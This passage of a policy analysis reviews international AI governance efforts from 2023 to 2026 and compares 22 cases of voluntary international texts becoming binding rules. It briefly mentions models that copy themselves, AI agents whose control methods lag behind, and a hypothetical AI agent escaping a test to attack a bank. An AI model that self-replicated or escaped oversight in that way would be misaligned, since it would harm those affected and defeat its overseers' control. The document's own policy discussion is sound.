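Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the first of its 11 points, developers should "take appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, including through tests by their own staff and independent outsiders. The drafters listed risks such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. Under other points, companies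 should publish their systems' limitations, share information about incidents and protect models against theft.

The G7 code describes the dangers of AI much more precisely than it describes developers' duties. It does not specify which tests to run, what result would make a model too dangerous to release, or who decides whether a company's measures were appropriate. A developer that spent one afternoon checking whether its model could help someone make a bioweapon could say it had followed the code. The G7 governments took on no duty to check whether developers comply.

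In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the "voluntary application" of the Hiroshima AI code of conduct, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD responded with a public questionnaire, which opened on 7 February 2025, as its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* records. The questionnaire covers areas such as risk identification, information security and safety research, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Companies write their own answers, and the OECD publishes them on its website.

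### What the company reports are worth

By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the questionnaire, designed partly for small companies, and announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. At the end of November the OECD listed 60 reports from about 44 organisations, many of which had reported twice. Only about 20 of those that pledged had published a report on the new form, and Mistral AI, the leading French developer, was not among them.

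The growth in the number of reporting organisations matters little for frontier AI, because only a few of them train frontier models. The list includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all reported, but Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the list.

The OECD doesn't verify the reports and warns that publication is not an endorsement. Its study of the first reports found that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). That may well be true, but the study relied on self-reports from companies that had chosen to take part. No independent study of the reports seems to exist.

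Unlike the OECD's bribery reviews, its AI reporting involves no examiners and no published criticism. A company that stops reporting faces no penalty. The reports still allow customers and journalists to compare what companies say they do, and a company that lied in one could face a case under national laws against deceptive business practices.

### Evian and the "trusted partners"

The G7 then shifted its focus from safety towards adoption. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, its leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity". The follow-up work included a competition to get more AI into government services and a plan to help small companies use it (G7 France: The Évian Summit, *From commitments to coordination*, 2026).

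Frontier AI returned to the G7 agenda at Evian, France, in June 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies joined the leaders for a working lunch. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima Process, even though the OECD had relaunched its questionnaire less than three weeks earlier.

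The main passage on frontier AI is one paragraph of the economic statement, in which the G7 leaders make requests that officials could satisfy by holding a few meetings. The leaders "ask" finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" opportunities and potential risks with supervisors and technology companies. They also ask the G7's group of cybersecurity experts to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and they "encourage" more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies.

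A weakly worded G7 commitment can still produce results, as the history of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows. But G7 leaders created FATF as a new body in 1989, while at Evian they gave the AI work to existing groups and set no deadline.

Bitter (2026) is more positive about Evian in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, pointing out that the leaders also agreed to share data and to work towards "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. Shared testing methods would be a useful first step, since two governments cannot agree on a safety limit if they measure different things. But the agreement doesn't commit anyone to run the tests or act on the results.

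The most consequential idea at the G7 summit was a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The leaders discussed it, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, but it was not in the economic statement. On 12 June, three days before they met, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. The order was temporary, but it showed the other G7 governments that Washington could cut off their access overnight. President Macron said after the summit that he expected progress on the scheme within weeks.

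The scheme is about access to the models, and the reports mention no safety duties for those who join. But it could become a means of enforcement. If the United States required partners to protect the models against theft, a country that failed to do so would risk losing access, like a diamond exporter that breaks the Kimberley rules. Enforcement would depend on one government's decisions, however, and the partners would have no similar leverage over the United States.

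### The Carolina Principles

The United States used its 2026 presidency of the G20 to argue against new AI rules. On 1 September, as technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members not to create new organisations to oversee AI development, Rozen reported. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then told the delegates that countries signing the American text had agreed to avoid entirely new AI regulations, according to Rozen and Whittington.

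The ministers endorsed the text the next day. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) does not call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that it does. In its nearest provisions, ministers "aim to" apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", and to focus any new regulation on problems that existing law cannot deal with. A government that considered frontier AI such a problem could set up a new regulator without departing from the Principles.

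The words "We aim to" introduce all 24 principles. Most are about research funding, faster permits and getting inventions to market, and the word "safety" does not appear in the Principles. One is for governments to consider what they lose when regulation delays a new technology. Another is to support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision with some rules suspended.

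The longer G20 (2026) ministerial statement uses firmer verbs for adopting AI than for addressing its risks. Ministers "will pursue practical measures" to buy and use AI in public services, and "will ensure" that people learn the skills for an AI-driven job market. They affirm that consumers will decide which models best meet their needs "through free market competition". Consumers have no way of finding out whether a chatbot that writes good letters would also help a stranger attack a power grid.

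Both texts also "call on members to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. Each government can cite this clause if anyone, including the United States, uses the Principles to challenge its laws. This probably made the text easier for the EU and China to accept.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as the unanimous view of the G20. But the United States had excluded South Africa from the year's meetings, according to the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*. The text is attributed only to the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill".

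The US government had not settled its own policy either. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that the White House had finished, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. Officials were also debating whether to create an AI regulator modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers, even as the administration urged other countries not to create that kind of institution. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen says in Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) that the EU and the US often end up addressing the same safety concerns.

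The company leaders at the meeting disagreed too. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told governments to regulate actual harm, not "theoretical and hypothetical harm". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked them to set up safety tests for AI systems. The ministers did not take up the idea.

### Canada, China and the Miami summit

Before the meeting, Canada said it would argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". Afterwards, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would protect Canadians "on our own terms" and continue with its bills on privacy and online harms (Hemmadi, 2026, *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules*). Under the sovereignty clause, Canada could both support the Principles and pass the bills.

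China sent its science minister, Yin Hejun, and Kratsios said China had signed. The Chinese embassy did not immediately comment. A week later the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a critical commentary by a researcher at Fudan University. The researcher argued that the United States wanted light rules abroad so that its companies could sell more AI there, while it used export controls to keep advanced chips from China. Developing countries, the researcher argued, would get cheap access at first and then become dependent. This is one scholar's view, not an official position, but it fits China's campaign to present itself as the better partner for those countries.

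G20 leaders are due to consider the Principles in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 4 December the Russian diplomat Marat Berdyev said the draft declaration was well advanced but members still disagreed about trade, according to РИА Новости's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026). Life.ru, a Russian news site, dates the last round of talks to 11 and 12 December and reports that the United States wants the leaders to accept some one-sided trade restrictions and reopen the WTO rule that members must normally offer each other equal tariffs.

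Neither report mentions a dispute over AI. The risk for the Principles is that the leaders fail to agree on trade and the United States issues a chair's statement, as it did after the finance ministers' meeting in Asheville. The Principles would then lose some prestige, but their legal status would not change.

### A UN panel that makes no recommendations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, companies and other groups. Both deal only with non-military AI. The United States later opposed the panel, and in February 2026 it and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members. The appointments needed only a majority and passed by 117 votes to 2.

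The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its findings, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, include that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A safety rule that neither country accepted would therefore leave about 90% of that computing power uncovered.

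The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence. They had good reason, since governments that dislike a proposal often attack the science behind it. But their decision leaves the next step to the Dialogue, which has no agreed text to work on.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 UN members invited. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building AI skills and infrastructure as their first priority, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

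Some participants in a later discussion at Brookings, a Washington research institute, thought the meeting had given poorer countries their first real chance to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A secretary-general can propose such a framework but cannot make governments negotiate one. Guterres also leaves office on 31 December, so a successor would have to pursue the idea. A year could be enough, since negotiators wrote the Anti-Bribery Convention in about six months, but their governments had already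 agreed to have a treaty when they started.

Besides its voluntary standards, the ITU has mostly worked on access to AI. In July 2026 it launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to cooperate on identifying risks but set no limits on what companies could build.

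The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the only text in the table with a clearly testable safety duty. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised three things:

1. It would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025.
2. The framework would define the level of severe risk that the company considered intolerable.
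3. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

Anyone can check whether a company kept the first promise, to publish a safety framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted 12 of the 20 companies with published frameworks. The other eight had missed the deadline and faced no consequences. Still, that is a better result than most voluntary texts achieve, and some of the companies might not have written a framework otherwise.

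The third promise matters more but is much harder to check. For example, a company's framework might prohibit releasing a model that gives a novice "significant" help in making a biological weapon. The company chooses the tests, judges what counts as significant, and can rewrite the framework before its next release. An outsider could prove a breach only if the company released a model after publishing results clearly over its own limit.

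Ministers in Seoul also intended to work out shared risk thresholds by the next summit. These would have removed some of the companies' discretion, but the Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce any. About 60 signatories there endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security.

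The United States, Britain, China and more than 80 other countries endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete safety commitments. In little more than two years, the number of endorsing countries had roughly tripled and the subject had widened from catastrophic risk to the benefits of AI for development.

The summits' most practical legacy may be the national institutes that test frontier models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit. Tanner and colleagues record that the American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements let government experts examine models before release, which no G7, G20 or UN text provides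 for, but they are voluntary and a company can withdraw.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

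The promise to share alerts is easier to check than the testing promise. If a journalist uncovered a serious incident that a company had kept to itself, the company would have to explain why it broke its promise. But the signatories set no deadline for sending an alert, so the company could say it had been about to send one. The testing promise is weaker still because it applies only "where appropriate", and a company can always argue that a particular test was inappropriate.

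The Call is narrower than the Delhi declaration but addresses the problem more directly, since its subject is safety and its signatories include companies that build frontier models. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Governments and companies lose nothing by not signing, because the signatories offered each other no benefit, such as easier access to their markets, that they could deny to non-signatories.

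### China's organisation and the talks with Washington

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement around the time of the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, and China plans to base it in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Countries can set up a permanent organisation without promising to restrict their own developers.

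The United States is building its own group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI. Neither group is likely to produce rules that bind both the United States and China.

The United States and China also agreed directly, in November 2023, to hold official talks on AI, and they met in Geneva six months later. The most significant result came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The rule is clear, but outsiders cannot check whether either country follows it, because neither would let anyone inspect its nuclear command systems.

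After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments proposed a new dialogue on reducing AI risks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise them to exchange technical practices and leave out anything that resembles an arms control treaty. They believe the 2024 meeting stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical experts. Their plan is modest enough to survive a dispute over chips, but exchanging practices would not oblige either side to adopt them.

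In September the United States announced that it and China would hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be useful even without further agreement. For instance, if an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, an early warning from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack.

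Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Bessent had described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but Voice of America (2026) reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

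## What the cases show about size, speed and hardening

The 22 rules and attempted rules below range from ship radio in 1903 to autonomous weapons in 2026. For each case, the years run from the first voluntary text to when the first binding treaty, national law or regional law took effect. The AI texts governments have agreed since 2023 are too recent to include.

| Case | First voluntary text | First binding rule in effect | Years | States covered | Means of enforcement | When a major power refused or left |
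|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | 1990 | 1991, EU directive | 1 | Over 200 committed | Peer review, public lists, banks | FATF suspended Russia but did not blacklist it |
| Missile exports | 1987 | 1990, US sanctions law | 3 | 35 | Export licences, US sanctions | China stayed out; the US loosened its own reading |
| Bank capital | 2009 | 2013, national laws | 4 | 27 | Supervisors, public grades | US delay spread to Britain and the EU |
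| Derivatives clearing | 2009 | 2012, national laws | 3 | 17 of 24 | National regulators | The EU started late and paid no penalty |
| Foreign bribery | 1994 | 1999, treaty | 4.8 | 46 | Prosecutors, peer review | The US paused enforcement; China never joined |
| Profit shifting | 2013 | 2018, treaty | 5 | About 100 | Peer review, EU blacklist | Others went ahead without the US |
| Taxing rights (Pillar One) | 2021 | None | – | None | None | The treaty could not start without the US |
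| Minimum tax (Pillar Two) | 2021 | 2024, national laws | 2.2 | 46 | Other countries collect the tax | The US won an exemption |
| Privacy | 1980 | 1985, Convention 108 | 5.1 | About 55 | Fines and transfer limits under EU law | US companies needed special arrangements |
| AI principles | 2019 | 2024, EU AI Act | 5.2 | 27 | Fines | The US signed a separate treaty but has not ratified it |
| Radio | 1903 | 1908, treaty | 4.9 | Nearly all of 194 | Interference, loss of protection | The US joined in 1912; Russia jams satellites |
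| Phone and data traffic | None | 1990, treaty; 2015 revision | – | 89 signed the revision | None | The US and most of Europe kept the old text |
| Outer space | 1963 | 1967, treaty | 3.8 | 118 | Each country's surveillance | No major power stayed out |
| The Moon | None | 1984, treaty | – | 17 | Visits | The US, Russia and China never joined |
| Human cloning (UN) | 1997 | None | – | None | National criminal law | The US rejected a narrow treaty |
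| Hacking by states | 2010 | None | – | None | Accusations, sanctions | Russia and China opposed a text on enforcement |
| Cybercrime (Council of Europe) | 1989 | 2004, treaty | 14.8 | 82 | Police and courts | Russia and China never joined |
| Cybercrime (UN) | 2000 | None yet | – | 3 of the 40 it needs | Police and courts | The US has not signed |
| Blinding lasers | None | 1998, treaty | – | About 110 | Military law | The US dropped its opposition |
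| Autonomous weapons | 2019 | None | – | None | None | The US and Russia prevented negotiations |
| Landmines | 1993 | 1999, treaty | 5.2 | About 160 | Criminal law, yearly reports | The US, Russia and China never joined |
| Cluster munitions | 2007 | 2010, treaty | 3.5 | About 110 | Criminal law, yearly reports | The US, Russia and China never joined |

Nineteen of the 22 cases began with a voluntary text, and 14 of those 19 (74%) now have a binding rule in effect. Human cloning counts as a failure because the Council of Europe wrote its narrow ban separately from the UNESCO and UN declarations. Privacy and AI are doubtful successes because the OECD's texts supplied few of the duties that lawmakers later imposed. Without privacy and AI, the rate is 12 out of 17 (71%).

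Half of the 14 rules took four years or less, and only the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention took much longer than five. National and regional laws took a median of three years, compared with five for treaties. But the table gives the date of the first law, and other governments often followed many years later. The times also depend on the starting date chosen, which for bribery is 1994, although the United States had been asking for a common ban since the 1970s.

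### How often soft law hardens

A rate of 74% is much too high for soft law in general, because people write about recommendations that became treaties, such as the ban on bribery, and hardly anyone remembers the ones that did not. To get a fair rate, researchers would have to start from a complete list of voluntary texts and look up what happened to each.

The OECD comes closest to having such a list. OECD (2025) counts around 500 legal instruments since the organisation's creation, 270 of them still in force. The vast majority are not legally binding, but the published total has no breakdown by type, so the rate at which nonbinding instruments led to treaties depends on some guesses. The bribery recommendation clearly led to an OECD treaty, which gives a rate of 1 ÷ 450, or 0.2%, if 450 of the 500 are nonbinding. If ten less famous ones did too, the rate is 11 ÷ 450, or 2.4%. The profit-shifting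 treaty doesn't count here because the OECD's Council only noted the measures behind it and never adopted them as a legal instrument, as the OECD's *Standard-Setting Review* (2021) explains.

These figures leave out recommendations that governments copied into their own laws, which are probably much more common. They also include many texts that nobody would want to turn into a treaty, such as a standard definition of foreign direct investment.

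The OECD shows no recent sign of moving towards binding rules. Between May 2024 and June 2025 it adopted or updated 15 instruments. Four were binding Decisions that updated existing rules on seeds, fruit and vegetables, tractors and waste shipments. The five new texts were all nonbinding. The Recommendation on quantum technologies that ministers welcomed in June 2026 was also nonbinding, according to OECD (2026).

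An OECD text is also much more likely to end in repeal than in a treaty. The OECD's *Standard-Setting Progress Report* (2020) records 38 new instruments and 56 repeals between 2016 and 2020. Some of the repeals came from merging several old texts into one, but in July 2017 the Council removed 32 outdated instruments at once, 12% of those in force.

*G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) counts 3,656 G20 commitments at 19 leaders' summits from 2008 to 2024. Five of the G20's projects clearly became law in many countries: bank capital, clearing, the reporting of derivatives trades, profit shifting and the minimum tax. Five out of 3,656 is 0.14%, which is certainly too low because leaders repeated promises from summit to summit and each repetition adds to the total. A very generous estimate, which counts all 325 commitments on financial regulation and all 116 on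 tax as having become law, gives a rate of only 12%, though some promises on other subjects must have become law too.

The UN General Assembly has passed thousands of resolutions, and no complete count exists of the declarations that led to treaties. At least eight did:

| Subject | Declaration | Treaty in force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space | 1963 | 1967 | 4 |
| Racial discrimination | 1963 | 1969 | 6 |
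| Torture | 1975 | 1987 | 12 |
| Discrimination against women | 1967 | 1981 | 14 |
| Enforced disappearance | 1992 | 2010 | 18 |
| Civil and political rights | 1948 | 1976 | 28 |
| Rights of the child | 1959 | 1990 | 31 |
| Rights of disabled people | 1975 | 2008 | 33 |

Of 15 well-known General Assembly declarations, eight, or about half, were followed by a UN treaty of their own. The other seven concern religious intolerance (1981), minorities (1992), violence against women (1993), human rights defenders (1998), cloning (2005), indigenous peoples (2007) and peasants (2018). Because the count covers only well-known declarations, the share may differ for the rest. Where a treaty followed, the median delay was 16 years, so the four or five years typical of the technology and finance cases may be a poor guide to how long the General Assembly takes.

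The number of new treaties puts a rough ceiling on the share of G7 and G20 commitments that become treaties. *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, by Elsig and Milewicz, draws on a data set of 76 treaties from 1990 to 2005 that were open to every country, dealt with a global concern and did more than adjust an earlier treaty. That is fewer than five a year. The G7 made 148 commitments at its 2025 summit and the G20 made 174 at its 2024 summit, 322 in total. If governments still conclude such treaties at the same pace, and every one grows out of a G7 or G20 commitment, about 1.5% of the commitments would become treaties open to every country.

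There is no reliable global figure for how often voluntary texts become binding. As a guess, a text picked at random has a 1% or 2% chance of becoming a treaty, and a higher but unknown chance of entering some country's law. If governments keep returning to a subject, the chance of binding rules on it is far higher, perhaps about 50%, but those rules can take decades.

The low rate of hardening is partly deliberate. Bradley and colleagues collected 3,000 American nonbinding agreements, mainly joint statements with other governments and formal agreements that departments and agencies conclude. Officials presumably made most of them nonbinding because they did not want a treaty. Nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow even executive agreements, which are binding but skip the Senate's two-thirds vote. If nonbinding agreements continue to multiply, the share that hardens will fall even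 if governments make as many binding rules as before.

### What compliance scores measure

Governments can keep a promise that never becomes law. Research groups at the University of Toronto have scored the G7's promises since 1996 and the G20's since its first leaders' summit. For each promise, analysts give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, or −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. They average these marks to get a score s, which they convert into a percentage:

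percentage = (s + 1) ÷ 2

In November 2024, for example, the G20 leaders promised to work with digital platforms on transparency and responsibility. Thirteen members got +1, seven got 0 and Mexico got −1:

s = (13 − 1) ÷ 21 = 0.57

(0.57 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.79, or 79%

That percentage is easy to misread because it gives credit for partial compliance. Only 13 of the 21 members (62%) complied fully, and the score would still have been 50% if every member had complied only in part.

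*2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives the G20 an average compliance score of 70% for 2024, based on 13 of its 174 commitments. The G7's latest average is 80%, down from 92% a year earlier, based on 20 of the 148 commitments it made in Canada in June 2025 (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*). The six G7 commitments on digital technology averaged 91%. The two about AI, one to support its adoption by small companies and one to use it in energy systems, each scored 88%, but neither was about safety.

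To earn full marks on digital platforms, a government had to take "strong action" in meetings with platforms and others, such as campaign groups. Wu and Kaur give the example of helping a meeting reach consensus on safeguards. Full marks did not require a new law or any disclosure by platforms. China, which requires its platforms to censor their users, got +1, while the United States got 0.

The scores also tend to exclude slow and difficult promises, because analysts select ones that are measurable and that governments can act on within a year. Analysts also count actions a government took after a summit, even if it would have taken them anyway.

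As a result, the scores do not distinguish promises that changed the law from those that did not. From 2008 to 2024 the G20 averaged 76% on financial regulation, where it produced new capital rules around the world, and 75% on digital technology, where it produced no comparable rule.

### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states comply with most of their treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had concluded from the high rate of compliance that enforcement mattered little. Downs and colleagues defined the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

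Suppose a government already inspects 90 factories a year. If it promises to inspect 90, it will comply fully and nothing will change. If it promises 200 and manages 150, it breaks its promise but inspects 60 more factories than before. The first promise would get the higher compliance score.

The G7's results fit this argument. In the 2025 round, all members earned full marks for promoting investment in quantum technology, which they were already doing. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise that required governments to produce something new, a roadmap for trade in critical minerals with criteria for a minimum standard.

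Kirton concludes more hopefully from the G20 figures that members comply better on subjects where they make more commitments. Macroeconomic policy has the most commitments, 530, and the highest compliance score, 81%. But development has the second most, 415, and scores only 68%, while terrorism has 49 and scores 77%. Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because leaders may make more promises on subjects where promises are easy to keep.

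The argument about depth is limited, however, because an easy promise can lead to a harder one later, as the 1994 bribery recommendation did. A single year's score does not measure this.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

A text that becomes a treaty may still fail. The largest study of whether treaties work, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, took Steven Hoffman and colleagues ten years and was published in 2022. The team screened 24,096 records from 11 databases to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, as the lead author recounts for Democracy Without Borders. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

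Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers to use enforcement mechanisms, which could make environmental and other treaties more effective. They found no other feature under drafters' control that had the same potential. They also found that the treaties that worked did so mainly by changing what governments and officials considered normal, rather than through slow legal processes.

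That is good evidence against assuming that a treaty will work because it is binding. The evidence that enforcement makes treaties work is weaker. Governments accept penalties more readily where they already want a rule to succeed, so the treaties with enforcement might have done better anyway. Researchers have also evaluated only the treaties for which they could find data, out of more than 250,000 worldwide.

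Voluntary texts are not an easy alternative. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examined a World Health Organization (WHO) code that asks rich countries to limit recruitment of health workers from countries with shortages. The researchers interviewed people in four high-income countries 11 months after the code's adoption and again after four years. Both times, most interviewees said the code had not significantly changed policy.

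The cases fit the finding about trade and finance fairly well, since most of the rules that changed conduct in many countries concern banks, taxes or market access. FATF also fits the finding about enforcement, although its standards are not a treaty.

### Small groups and large ones

Consensus becomes harder to reach as a forum grows. If each government independently has a 98% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that nobody objects is 87% for the seven G7 countries, 46% for the OECD's 38 members, 8% for the 128 parties to the weapons convention and 2% for the UN's 193 members. Real governments do not decide independently, since many follow their allies and few small countries will block a text alone. But a large forum is more likely to include a government that wants to stop the rule.

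Negotiators can avoid an objection by weakening the text. IEJ's *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026), on the G20's Johannesburg summit, calls this a trade-off between ambition and agreement. The OECD's 2021 review claims that the organisation agrees on standards faster because its members are like-minded.

In 12 of the 19 cases that began with a voluntary text, a limited club or a group of willing governments wrote the binding rule, and all 12 rules took effect. In the other seven, negotiations were open to most or all countries. Only two of those, on outer space and the minimum tax, produced a rule that took effect. The United States and the Soviet Union settled most of the space treaty between themselves.

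The cases may exaggerate the contrast between clubs and universal forums, because failed clubs are easy to forget. For example, OECD members spent three years negotiating a treaty on foreign investment and abandoned it in 1998. The universal forums also received some of the hardest subjects, including autonomous weapons and hacking by governments. Still, adding a few failed clubs would probably not close the gap between 12 out of 12 and two out of seven.

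Supporters of broad negotiations say that governments are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. Elsig and Milewicz tested part of this claim on the 52 treaties in their data set that required signature and ratification as separate steps. Countries with larger delegations at the talks were more likely to sign, perhaps because diplomats wanted something to show for their work. But these countries did not ratify faster, because ratification depended more on politics at home. After the attacks of September 2001, the number of countries that had signed the UN treaty against terrorist financing rose from 42 to 131 in three months, but many took much longer to ratify it.

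A club still has to get outsiders to follow its rules. The OECD's *Raising the Bar* (2019) reports that countries outside the organisation had formally joined its instruments 785 times by 2019. With 253 instruments in force, that is an average of about three outsiders per instrument. FATF's standards spread to nearly every country, mainly because outsiders expected to lose money if they ignored them. About 160 countries joined the landmine treaty without such a threat, but the largest military powers did not. Starting small and expanding later therefore works best when the members control something that outsiders need.

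Another approach is to start with a broad treaty and add stricter protocols. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how parties to the WHO's tobacco convention adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, which took effect in 2018. It also warns that treaty talks can fail or produce an unworkable agreement, and that any benefits come late. The ozone treaties are the best argument for this approach, because the stricter protocol followed the broad convention by only two years.

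### Coordination and restraint

Coordination rules, such as a shared distress frequency for ships, need little enforcement. Rules of restraint, such as bans on bribery, are harder to keep because one side can gain by breaking them while everyone else complies.

Whether a rule hardens also depends on whom it restrains. Rules on bank capital and bribery, which restrain companies, have hardened, while rules on hacking and autonomous weapons, which restrain governments themselves, have not. The two military bans that governments agreed to quickly, on nuclear weapons in orbit and blinding lasers, covered weapons that the main powers did not need.

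A treaty's subject also limits which kinds of enforcement can work. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* compares enforcement in several fields. Trade rules can rely on retaliation because countries exchange benefits. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, and their parties rely on reports and individual complaints. In disarmament, one cheater can endanger everyone, so independent inspection matters most. By this reasoning, a trade treaty's penalties would do little good in a disarmament treaty if nobody could detect violations.

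The landmine treaty showed that governments can accept real limits on their weapons, but the five European withdrawals suggest that those limits may not last when a hostile neighbour has never joined the treaty.

### The largest power

The United States was a main sponsor of six of the 14 rules that took effect, covering missile exports, money laundering, bank capital, clearing, bribery and outer space. All six took less than five years. But American support was not enough by itself. The United States failed to get a bribery treaty from the UN in the 1970s or a total ban on cloning in the 2000s.

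American opposition stopped a rule when the procedure gave the United States a veto, as with Pillar One and autonomous weapons. It weakened the minimum tax because the United States could threaten countries that applied the tax. When the United States had no veto and did not retaliate, as with profit shifting and landmines, other countries went ahead, but the rule did not bind the United States, whose participation mattered most.

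Compliance scores give some indication of how well American promises survive a change of president. The United States scored 27% on the G20's 2024 commitments, the lowest of any member, but 73% on the G7's 2025 commitments, the same as France. The assessment periods partly overlapped. President Biden had agreed to the G20 text, which included promises on climate, health and gender equality, two months before leaving office. President Trump agreed to the G7 text, which included promises on AI, quantum technology and border control. The simplest explanation is that the government kept the promises it still supported.

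The United States boycotted the G20's November 2025 summit (Kirton 2025, *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit*). The other members still made 195 commitments, 21 more than the year before, according to the G20 Research Group.

Legally binding promises do take longer to abandon. The American bribery law and the OECD treaty both survived the pause in enforcement, whereas the new administration could drop the G20's promise on gender equality without repealing anything.

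## Which forum could carry AI safety rules

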